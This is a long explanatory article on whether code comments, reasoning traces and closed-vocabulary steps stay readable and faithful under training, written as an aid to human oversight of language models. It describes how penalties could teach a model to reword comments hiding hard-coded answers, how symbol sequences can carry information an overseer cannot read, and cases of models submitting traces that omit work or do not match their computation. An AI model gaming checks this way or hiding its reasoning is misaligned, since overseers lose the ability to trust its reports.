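| Comments | Excess instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | −6.0% (±15.2) | 39.8% (±7.4) |
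| Free-form | +83.6% (±51.6) | 38.5% (±7.6) |
| None | +84.1% (±63.3) | 38.3% (±7.8) |

The reference sets average about two instructions, so these large percentages amount to roughly two instructions against four. The results come from 64 tasks and a single random seed, but the gap between structured and free-form comments is 89.6 points with an interval of ±47.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. The differences in requirements met are far too small to distinguish from chance.

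Free-form notes did no better than no notes. Chakrabarti had seen a similar problem in an earlier trial, where free-form notes recorded what a maintainer had done but not how it turned out, and later maintainers kept building on ideas that had failed. Another early design used a bounded note with evidence for each instruction, and its files still ended 57.8% too long. In the successful form, maintainers record the outcome as well as the intention. Chakrabarti tried five other forms before this one, so its margin in any one comparison may be somewhat overstated. But in a longer run of 51 rounds, its excess was 1.4%, compared with 211.3% without comments.

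A short file doesn't prove that maintainers used the comments' content well. In a separate experiment with three seeds, some maintainers saw structured comments from unrelated tasks. Their files were just as short, but the share of requirements met by the answers was 5.1 percentage points lower than when maintainers saw comments from the right task. Structured comments may therefore encourage maintainers to delete instructions regardless of the comments' content, while the content helps them choose which instructions to delete.

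Comments written long afterwards may also be useful. For 11 real instruction files, Chakrabarti had a stronger model reconstruct the reason for each instruction from the repository's history. A maintainer with these comments deleted 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% for one without. Two other models judged that the answers produced with the pruned files satisfied 44.2% and 37.6% of the applicable instructions, respectively. As with TRACE, the reconstructed reasons might not be the original ones, but they seem to have helped with later decisions.

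In all these experiments, the comments act as memory between separate model calls. It is much less clear whether writing a comment also improves the maintainer's reasoning at that moment. In one condition of the three-seed experiment, maintainers wrote comments that no later maintainer read. Their files ended with 35.9% too many instructions, compared with 56.0% without comments and 12.7% when later maintainers read them. This could mean that writing helps by itself, but the intervals around the first two figures are both wider than ±20 points. Chakrabarti also didn't test whether the hypothesis stated in a comment had actually led the maintainer to add the instruction.

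The executor, at least, didn't need the comments. When Chakrabarti let it read them, the share of requirements met changed by −1.7 points (±3.4), and the files grew longer. A developer could therefore keep structured notes for the model that maintains a file and remove them before the executor reads it.

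## How free text changes under reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far measured what free text does in a fixed model, but further training can change the text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, so comments that start out in plain English may not stay that way. Drift is a gradual change during training in what a field's text means or how readable it is.

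### How a reward reaches a comment

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. In the procedure that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes 16 outputs for each question, and each output *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. For an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output had the required layout. The algorithm then gives each output an advantage:

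*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The update raises the probability of every token in the output if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose 4 of 16 programs for the bus problem pass and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. Each passing program then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. In a passing program, the token `ceil` and every word of the comment above it get the same +1.73, because the algorithm does not measure how much each token contributed.

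Over many attempts, training still makes wording that tends to precede correct code more likely. Wording that makes no difference becomes more likely about as often as it becomes less likely, but these changes cancel only on average. If three of the four passing programs happen to use "round up" where others use "take the ceiling", the model will use "round up" slightly more often in the next set of attempts, and the reward does not reverse this.

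Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn event descriptions into English sentences. Many events allowed two correct wordings, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". In the least restricted runs, both wordings earned the same reward, and the model's preference for the shorter one after training ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed.

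Developers can limit such changes with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model. DeepSeek-R1's penalty had a small coefficient, 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so any earlier drift in wording became part of the new reference.

An outcome-based reward gives a model reason to keep the helpful information in a comment, but not much reason to write it in readable sentences. When Pan and colleagues paraphrased or compressed correct comments, the models that continued from them did no worse unless the rewriting removed specific information about the task. Even when the lines were put in random order, the models kept 68% of the gain from the comments on average.

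### What a length penalty does to comments

A length penalty gives the model a reason to shorten its text. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes such penalties as a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. A simple version is

reward = [1 if correct, 0 if not] − λ × (number of tokens),

where λ is the price of one token. Comments cost as much per token as code, and the checker doesn't need them. Here is how the comment in the bus program might change (all three versions are invented):

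```
# a part-filled bus still has to run, so round up    plain English
# part-filled bus runs -> round up                   abbreviated
# pfb^                                               private shorthand
```

A reader can still follow the second version. The third helps only a model that has learned to write `ceil` after it, and looks like a stray label to a reader. The program returns 4 with any of these versions.

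Clark and colleagues work out how far a length penalty should shift the choice between two wordings that are equally good for the task. If one is Δ tokens shorter and the KL penalty has strength β, then fully optimised training gives

new odds of the shorter wording = old odds × exp(λΔ/β).

With β = 0.04 and λ = 0.01, two of the tested values, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and saving ten multiplies them by about 12. With λ = 0.1, saving ten tokens multiplies the odds by about 70 billion, so even a very unlikely shorthand would eventually become the usual form. But training can reinforce only what the model writes, and a model will almost never write `# pfb^` by chance. It would more plausibly shorten its text gradually, first dropping "still", then "has to", then a whole clause.

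The same reward can also eliminate a comment altogether. If λ is 0.01 and a comment takes 12 tokens, deleting it reduces the length penalty by 0.12. Ignoring the KL penalty, keeping the comment increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 12 percentage points. A large λ may therefore eliminate comments before the model develops any shorthand.

In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty without a KL penalty always made the model favor the shorter wording. For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the short form's share exceeded 98% at every λ above zero. The model also came to favor the short form in other constructions with an optional "that", but in only one of four unrelated constructions.

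All these sentences were still ordinary English. The checker required every phrase of the event to appear word for word in the right grammatical role, which a checker never requires of a comment. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model drop optional words, but it doesn't show that the penalty leads to private shorthand.

*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes a largely failed attempt to produce such shorthand. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems, usually subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each token above or below a budget. In one run, the model learned to solve problems with a 10-token budget in about 270 tokens. It got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500.

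Stricter token budgets mostly destroyed the reasoning. When every problem had a budget of 50 tokens, the model largely stopped doing useful computation and adjusted its text to be exactly 50 tokens long. When the researchers lowered the budgets gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed generally legible. The researchers note that larger models or better reward functions might give a different result.

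Response length can also change a lot during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and its mean response length on one benchmark fell from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300. Such averages combine code with any surrounding text, so they don't show whether the comments became shorter, harder to read or less common.

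### Penalties on particular words

A developer might try to steer a model by penalising what its comments say. Suppose that some programs return the value a test expects without computing it, and that the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever a comment contains the word "hard-code". Suppose also that a program that does the computation passes 60% of the time and one that returns the expected value always passes. The average rewards in this invented case are:

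| What the code does | Comment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the answer | "add pupils and teachers" | 0.6 |
| Returns the expected value | "hard-code the expected value" | 0.5 |
| Returns the expected value | "use the known value" | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, both comments on the hard-coded program would earn 1.0. With the penalty, the first comment scores lowest, but the same code with the second comment scores highest. If the model ever tries the second wording, training will reinforce it. This doesn't require any intention to conceal, because the update makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely.

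Rerunning the program with a different number of pupils would avoid the problem, because the hard-coded version would fail whatever its comment said.

### Lemma plans in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The closest documented case in a structured format is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, where the issue was whether the formal output matched the model's prose, not how the prose was worded. In its chain-of-thought mode, each lemma in the prose plan should appear in the Lean proof as a `have` statement, which states and proves an intermediate result. The main reward depended only on whether Lean verified the proof, so a proof that didn't follow the plan could receive the same reward as one that did.

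Ren and colleagues noticed that, during reinforcement learning, the structure of the proofs often diverged from the plan. They don't say whether this became more common during training, so it may have been there from the start. Early in training, they added a consistency reward that penalised this mismatch by requiring every planned lemma to appear in the final proof. They say this improved accuracy, especially on complex multi-step theorems, but they give no figures alongside the claim.

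The reward ties the list of lemmas in the plan to the list in the proof. It doesn't ensure that the proof uses them. Suppose the plan for the bus theorem has two lemmas, that there are 146 people and that three buses are too few for them. This proof contains both:

```
1  theorem four_buses : 3 * 40 < 137 + 9 ∧ 137 + 9 ≤ 4 * 40 := by
2    have people : 137 + 9 = 146 := by norm_num
3    have too_few : 3 * 40 < 146 := by norm_num
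4    norm_num
```

Lean verifies lines 2 and 3, but line 4 proves the theorem without using them. A reward that only checks that the planned lemmas are present would accept this proof, much as a structural audit accepts a typed record without checking its strings. The model could also make the two lists match by planning fewer lemmas.

As described, the consistency reward doesn't cover the rest of the text, including the plan's stated reasons for choosing a lemma and the comments inside the proof. The plan's wording could become terse or odd without affecting the reward, as long as the lemmas could still be matched.

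### Odd wording in chains of thought

Most evidence on how wording changes comes from unrestricted chains of thought, so it applies only indirectly to free-text fields. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and usually contains most of the model's reasoning, while a free-text field such as a code comment is short. The code around a comment might also keep its wording closer to what programmers write.

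DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore added a language-consistency reward:

reward for language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

In a comparison run without the language-consistency reward, consistency declined as training continued. Adding the reward left the model's maths performance about the same and made its coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the result more readable. The loss could mean that mixing languages helped a little with coding, or that the extra reward made training focus less on correctness. The formula also measures only which language the words belong to, so fluent English text could earn the full reward even if it made no sense.

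*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that chains of thought reverted during GRPO training to the language that dominated the model's original training data, and that performance in less common languages fell sharply. If comments behave the same way, a model trained on code with Korean comments might gradually switch to English, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* also reports stranger text in other runs. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and in some runs added a reward for unpredictability. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" began to appear in the middle of grade-school maths, while accuracy stayed level or rose. The researchers measured legibility by having another model, Grok 4 Fast, rate each chain of thought from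 0 to 100 on criteria such as grammar, word choice and ease of understanding.

The odd words didn't seem to help. The reasoning around them was coherent and contained the steps that led to the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the odd words. They based this on reading the transcripts and did not test it by removing the words. They also considered the high temperature somewhat unrealistic, since it degraded the final answers as well as the reasoning.

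In another set of runs, the model earned reward for diverging from its reference model. It often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which increased the divergence without changing the solution. A model writing code could similarly put such text in a comment after the last line without affecting the program.

A judge rating fluent reasoning can overlook missing steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead measured how often weaker models could finish a problem when given the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to write chains of thought that helped weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39).

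The pattern had exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and ranked first. The researchers compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the correlation doesn't show that training made any model's text less useful.

Clark and colleagues also counted features that make sentences harder to process, such as rare word pairs, stacked nouns and missing relative pronouns, in the visible replies of 14 models. They then translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see how a plainer version would read. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference between the original and back-translated sentences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. This is consistent with a change during later training, but doesn't isolate the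 effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the change isn't inevitable.

### How well models can control the text

Drift can occur without a model choosing its wording for a purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives some reason to doubt that present models could choose their wording in this way. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models benchmark problems and an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the chains of thought complied. Models often recognised partway through that they were breaking the instruction and continued to break it.

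Models had less control after more reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's score fell more than tenfold during training on maths. Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced control. OpenAI acknowledges that following such instructions is only a proxy, and that it doesn't know why control is low or whether it will stay low.

These results may not apply to comments, which are usually part of the visible output. Across 14 models and 10 prompts, Pan and colleagues found that models mostly adjusted the number and style of their comments when told to, but had less control over how useful the comments were. The best prompt recovered only about 24% of the gain that comments from a stronger model provided.

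The difference also matters for how developers train models. OpenAI says it is committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. A comment in submitted code falls outside such a commitment if the developer treats it as part of the answer. Rewarding answers that people like might then keep the comment readable, and penalising long answers might shorten it.

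### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tracked the wording of comments, names or notes fields during reinforcement learning. Studies of models that write code or proofs measure other things. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) plots rewards, response length and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. *CoRT* (2025) tracks measures such as how often a model uses code, how often the code runs and how many blocks it writes.

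*CodeMidas* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how much of the code an agent writes had already appeared in its reasoning. That share rose from 36% to 63% during training. This is another reason to turn off thinking mode in an experiment on comments.

A suitable training setup nearly exists. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter coding model to insert blocks of free text in the middle of program statements. A program removes these blocks before testing the code. The model first learned the format from about 5,000 examples from a stronger model, then trained with GRPO on 14,000 programming problems. It received a reward of 0.9 for passing all the tests and 0.1 for including an opening block of reasoning and at least one block inside the code. The content of the blocks did not affect the reward.

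The missing experiment could use this setup with ordinary comments, no opening block and no reward for writing text. The experimenter would save the model every 50 steps and compare three kinds of run: one that rewards only passing the tests, one that also penalises length, and one that rewards only passing the tests but excludes comment tokens from the update. Each kind would need several seeds because Clark and colleagues' unpenalised runs ended with such different preferences.

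For each saved copy, the experimenter would count the comment tokens and run the masking test, with equal-length filler as a control. They would also give the comments to the original model, from before the reinforcement learning, and see whether they help it write correct code. Together, the two tests would distinguish several outcomes:

| Do the comments help the original model? | Does the trained model do worse with filler in their place? | Likely explanation |
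|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The comments still carry useful content in a form others can use |
| Yes | No | The trained model no longer needs them |
| No | Yes | The trained model may rely on private shorthand |
| No | No | The comments have become decoration or noise |

The third outcome would need a further check, because filler alone can disrupt a model. The experimenter could swap in comments that the trained model wrote for other problems, which would keep the style but remove the relevant content.

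The same saved copies would also work for studying names, using the renaming test and measuring how long the names become. Studying a notes field would require separate training runs, some with the field before the answer and others with it after, because text written after the answer can't affect it.

The runs that leave comments out of the update would also test a safeguard that is easy to implement. If the comments changed anyway, the cause would be the weights they share with the code, and the safeguard would be incomplete. If they stayed readable, the experimenter would still need to compare accuracy with the ordinary runs, because training would no longer directly reinforce helpful comments.

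## Whether a closed vocabulary limits what a model can compute

An overseer who doesn't trust comments, names or strings could ban them and restrict the model's reasoning to a closed vocabulary, a fixed, finite list of symbols with defined meanings. The theory in *CRANE* suggests that the model's ability to solve hard problems depends more on how many steps it may write than on the range of things it can express in each one.

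### What a model can compute in one step

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares this with a circuit, in which gates combine bits and pass the results to later gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Extra width lets a circuit do more things at once, but it needs more depth to carry out a longer series of steps that build on each other.

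TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. Each input length has its own circuit, and the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with input length, while the depth stays below a fixed limit. Earlier work had shown that such a circuit can simulate one step of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

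Banerjee and colleagues extend this result from one token to a whole answer. Their Proposition 3.1 covers any grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The longest output then has some fixed length of *N* tokens. If a circuit of depth *C* can simulate each step, stacking *N* of them gives a circuit of depth

*N* × *C*,

which doesn't grow with the length of the question. Blocking the disallowed tokens adds only a small, fixed operation to each step. Under such a grammar, the model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

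One example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether you can get from one particular point to another by following one-way links. A grammar that allows only "yes" or "no" gives the model a single step to work this out. Reachability is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL. Complexity theorists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that NL is larger than TC⁰, a class that contains every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve in one step. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can answer every reachability question in one step.

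This limit applies only as graphs grow without bound. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that some transformer with *d* layers can solve reachability on every graph with up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points. That is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. So Proposition 3.1 doesn't show that a real model needs intermediate steps for any particular small graph.

### Steps from a finite list

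Adding rules for intermediate steps to the grammar restores the lost power (Proposition 3.3). The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. At each step, the machine is in one of a finite number of states. It reads one symbol on each of its tapes, may replace it with a new one, and moves at most one place along each tape.

The language model writes one token for each of these steps, recording the machine's state, the symbols at its current positions and its moves. If γ₁ to γₗ are all the possible records, the grammar is

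output → steps answer
steps → step steps | nothing
step → γ₁ | γ₂ | … | γₗ

The printed grammar omits the "nothing" option that lets the steps end, but the proof assumes it. For any Turing machine that halts within a polynomial number of steps, some fixed-depth transformer can follow this grammar, simulate the machine and give its answer in the required format.

The number of step symbols doesn't depend on the length of the input. A machine with 10 states, 4 tape symbols and 3 tapes needs at most 10 × 4³ × 3³ = 17,280 step symbols, which is fewer than most language models have in their vocabularies. A single step symbol doesn't contain the whole tape, but the model can work out the contents of any cell from the earlier ones.

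The theorem requires room for many steps, but it does not require prose, because none of the added symbols can hold a comment, a name or a string.

### A search with ten symbols

Suppose that one-way roads join six bus stops:

A → B, A → C, C → D, D → F, E → F.

A model could work out whether a bus can get from A to F using ten symbols: the six letters A to F, ADD, VISIT, YES and NO. ADD puts a stop on the list of places the bus can reach, and VISIT starts checking the roads leading out of a stop.

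```
1  ADD A
2  VISIT A   ADD B   ADD C
3  VISIT B
4  VISIT C   ADD D
5  VISIT D   ADD F
6  YES
```

A checker needs only a few rules for this trace. The model may add the starting stop, or any new stop with a road from the one it last visited. It may visit only stops it has added. It may write YES only after adding F. It may write NO only after visiting every stop on the list and adding every stop their roads lead to. If the road from C to D were closed, the model would write NO after visiting C, and the checker could confirm that it had missed no reachable stops.

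Each symbol requires only a simple lookup, such as whether a road leads from C to a stop that isn't on the list yet. The trace keeps the list, so the model doesn't have to work out the whole route at once. With *n* stops, the trace has at most 2*n* entries before the answer. (On a large map, the model would have to number the stops with digits, because a separate symbol for each stop would make the vocabulary grow.)

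*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar search that takes at most on the order of *n*² steps, each consisting of two point numbers and two marks, one for "visited" and one for "still to visit". Models can also learn this kind of search. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), transformers trained on random graphs of 5 to 35 points reached perfect accuracy with a scratchpad whose length grew slightly faster than the number of links.

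### Limits of the theory

Under Proposition 3.3, a suitable model exists. The proof builds a model for each Turing machine, but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model or that an existing model could use an unfamiliar set of symbols. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly give a practical method for existing models.

Long traces also give a trained model more chances to make a mistake. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, consider a search with a single solution that lies *d* decisions deep. If the model has a probability *p* of overlooking the branch it needs at each decision, its chance of success is

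(1 − *p*)^(*d* − 1).

With 101 decisions, a model that overlooks the branch 1% of the time finds the solution in 37% of searches, and lowering that error rate to 0.1% raises the success rate to 90%.

Banerjee and colleagues leave open what happens under grammars that allow infinitely many outputs but have no rules for reasoning steps. Many practical formats are of this kind, and they can let a model write down intermediate work even though they weren't designed for it. For example, a grammar for arithmetic lets a model begin a formula with `0 * 146 +`, which stores an intermediate total without changing the result.

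Any fixed length limit makes the set of possible outputs finite, even if the model is allowed to write prose. One of Banerjee and colleagues' experiments had a 600-token limit, so Proposition 3.1 would, strictly speaking, apply to every method they tested. In practice, though, 600 tokens are plenty for a school maths problem.

A developer who only needs valid output can avoid the problem by leaving the intermediate steps unrestricted, as *SEVerA* (2026) does. But an overseer still gets unchecked prose.

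### CRANE's experiments

Banerjee and colleagues' practical method, also called CRANE, leaves the steps unrestricted too. The model reasons in prose, and the grammar applies only between the markers `<<` and `>>`, which enclose formal expressions. They compared it with a baseline that follows the grammar from the first token.

Their maths benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, replaces the numbers in grade-school problems with variables and asks for a formula. A solver checks whether the formula is equivalent to the correct one. These are the scores for four of the nine models:

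| Model | Direct answer, no grammar | Direct answer, grammar | Prose reasoning, no grammar | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

CRANE beat the grammar-only baseline with all nine models, by 3 to 18 points. Every score is a whole percentage, which suggests there were about 100 problems. If so, the 95% interval around Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 9-point gain is about ±13 points, so chance could explain the gain. The agreement among nine models is better evidence, although they all attempted the same problems.

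In the two direct-answer columns, adding the grammar never lowered any of the nine models' scores by more than one point. The baseline therefore seems to have done worse than CRANE because it lacked intermediate steps, and the grammar itself did little harm. This fits the theory, but Proposition 3.1 can't explain the gap by itself, because the grammar allows infinitely many formulas and every method had the same 600-token limit. CRANE's lead over prose without a grammar probably comes partly from better syntax. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 94% of CRANE's formulas were valid, compared with 82% of those written without a grammar.

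The second benchmark was FOLIO, the set of logic problems also used in *LINC*. Llama-3.1-8B solved 39.41% of 203 problems with the grammar alone and 46.31% with CRANE. But this grammar ends every line with a comment that can contain any text. It also allows predicate names of any length, so a name can express a whole condition. The model could therefore reason at length in prose even with the grammar alone, where it averaged 550 tokens per problem, compared with 450 with CRANE. The experiment compares two ways of allowing free text, and the 6.9-point difference has an interval of about ±10 points.

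Neither benchmark tests a closed vocabulary. Such a test would need another condition in which the model must choose its steps from a finite list, such as ADD and VISIT, before writing the formula.

### How much the symbols can carry

An overseer might hope that a small vocabulary at least leaves little room for hidden content. A string of *L* tokens, each chosen from *V* options, can carry at most

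*L* × log₂ *V* bits.

A free-text string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 332 bits. A step with eight options can carry 3 bits, so 111 steps can carry 333. The restricted trace must therefore be about five and a half times as long to hold as much as the free string. A closed vocabulary fixes the official meanings of the symbols, but it doesn't by itself limit how much information a sequence of them can carry.

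The limit depends on how many continuations the checker accepts. In the bus trace, the checker accepts stops B and C in either order. If the rules required the model to add stops alphabetically and visit them in the order it added them, each map would have only one valid trace, so the trace couldn't carry a hidden message.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, show that a model can learn to reason in a finite list of symbols that nobody can read. They added reserved tokens, labelled only with letters, to a model's vocabulary and used constrained decoding to block all other tokens until the answer began.

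At first, the training examples contained an ordinary chain of thought, followed by a series of reserved tokens and then the answer. The model could use the chain of thought when processing the reserved tokens, but it could use only the question and the reserved tokens when producing the answer. The chain of thought could therefore affect the answer only through those tokens. Later stages removed the chain of thought and used reinforcement learning to improve the reserved-token sequences.

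The trained models performed about as well as with an ordinary chain of thought on maths, instruction-following and multi-step questions, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Some of the benefit may come from the extra computation that each token allows, as with filler tokens. A parser would accept all of these sequences, but an overseer would learn nothing from them. A closed vocabulary is useful for oversight only if a checker enforces what each symbol means.

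### When the model doesn't follow the official meanings

Even then, the model may reach its answer in some other way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes, using a vocabulary of 944 tokens. Before giving a route, each model wrote a trace in the style of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A "create" step puts a square on the list to explore, and a "close" step marks it as explored. Both steps give the square's coordinates and two costs.

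A program checked each trace by carrying out its steps. It rejected any trace that entered a wall, jumped to a square that wasn't adjacent, closed a square that wasn't on the list, or led to a different route from the one the model gave.

On mazes without loops, a model trained on correct traces found a valid route 79.9% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained without traces. A third model learned from the same mazes, each paired with a trace from a different maze. It found a valid route 83.3% of the time, but none of its traces were valid, so its advantage over the model trained without traces can't have come from a correct search of the maze. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between reasoning tokens, which carry a computation forward, and reasoning text, which is what a reader takes the same tokens to mean.

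Outcome-based reinforcement learning can widen this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results for the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, tested on 1,000 mazes of the same type. The last row is the product of the other two.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Valid route | 56.2% | 89.1% |
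| Valid trace, among valid routes | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Valid route and valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |

An overseer who accepted only routes with a valid trace would have accepted fewer after training, even though the model had become much better at finding routes. Training doesn't always reduce trace validity, which rose from 97.1% to 98.2% in the model trained and tested on mazes without loops.

This is drift in a closed vocabulary, which a program can measure exactly, unlike drift in comments. A developer could also use the program to reward valid traces during training, but as with the planned lemmas in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model could learn to write valid steps without using those steps.

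### Closed traces written after free-form thinking

Lu and colleagues designed fixed formats for reasoning traces so that rules could check the traces against correct ones generated by a program. They asked six existing reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to record their work in these formats. The last column gives examples of what such rules can check.

| Task | Form of an entry | What a rule can check |
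|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | `CHECK(position)==count` | The position exists and contains the letter |
| Find the largest number in each sliding window | `CHECK(start,end)==maximum` | The trace includes every window and the maximum is right |
| List all orderings of some numbers | `CHECK(path)` and `BACKTRACK(path)` | The trace skips or repeats no branch and backtracks to the right place |
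| Make 24 from four numbers | `ATTEMPT(expression)==value` | The expression uses each number once and has the stated value |

An 8-billion-parameter model had to count the letter "h" in an 80-character string. Its trace listed an "h" at positions 41, 44, 70, 82 and 94, with one entry for each, and gave a total of five. The correct count is four. A rule can reject positions 82 and 94 because they lie beyond the end of the string, and position 41 because it contains a "b". In prose, a reader would have to find these mistakes among about a hundred lines of working. In another case, a model wrote 25 sliding-window entries instead of 26 because it had miscounted the numbers at the start.

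Lu and colleagues let the models write free-form text of any length before giving the trace, so important information could be left out of the trace. In this text, QwQ-32B predicted that a list had nine possible orderings. It then wrote that showing every step was impractical and that its answer would be incomplete, and submitted a trace containing two orderings. The format had no symbol for an unfinished search, so the trace ended with the same `END()` as a complete one.

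Comparing a trace with a correct one shows which orderings are missing, but not that the model decided to leave them out. In the game of making 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried dozens of expressions in its thinking but listed only a small subset in the final trace. Such a trace would pass rules that check each listed attempt, because nothing in it shows that the model made others.

Generating a correct trace for comparison also requires a program that can already solve the problem. Such a program works well for testing models, but an overseer who had one would hardly need the model's answer. The rules for the bus trace don't require a solver because they check each step against the map. They could be used on a map nobody has solved, provided someone can state in advance what counts as a legal step.

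## What structured output costs in accuracy

Theory can show that some model could solve a problem in a given format, but not how accurately existing models answer in it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that asking for JSON, XML or YAML lowered scores on reasoning tasks. Three months later, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for the structured-output vendor dottxt, that the paper's prompts and schemas weren't comparable. Both sides had given the model a field for its reasoning, and much of the dispute was about whether that field came before the answer and whether the prompt described it.

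### The order of two fields

Tam and colleagues used records with two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. For the bus problem, a model could write them in either order:

```
1  {"reason": "146 people at 40 per bus is 3.65, so round up", "answer": 4}
2  {"answer": 4, "reason": "146 people at 40 per bus is 3.65, so round up"}
```

A program that looks up "answer" treats the two records as the same, but only in line 1 can the working affect the answer.

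In one of the tasks, Last Letter, the model must give the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes NRDN. Tam and colleagues requested JSON either through an instruction that specified the fields or through JSON mode, a provider setting meant to produce valid JSON. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every Last Letter reply.

| Model and task | Prose | JSON instruction | JSON mode |
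|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |

Gemini did at least as well with the JSON instruction as in prose on Last Letter, so JSON syntax alone can't explain its 0.7% score in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues attribute the large drops in JSON mode to the order of the fields. Parsing errors account for some of the other losses. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% with the JSON instruction, and about 60% of its JSON replies contained parsing errors.

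Kurt also found that the JSON-mode prompt for Llama included an instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. The Last Letter schema allowed up to 250 characters of reasoning, then required an answer of exactly four capital letters. Accuracy on Last Letter was 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it, and constrained decoding was ahead by 1 and 3 points on the other two tasks. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so the 4-point gain amounts to six questions, and its 95% interval is about ±10 points. The rerun is therefore good evidence that constrained decoding doesn't greatly reduce accuracy on these tasks, though only weak evidence that it improves it.

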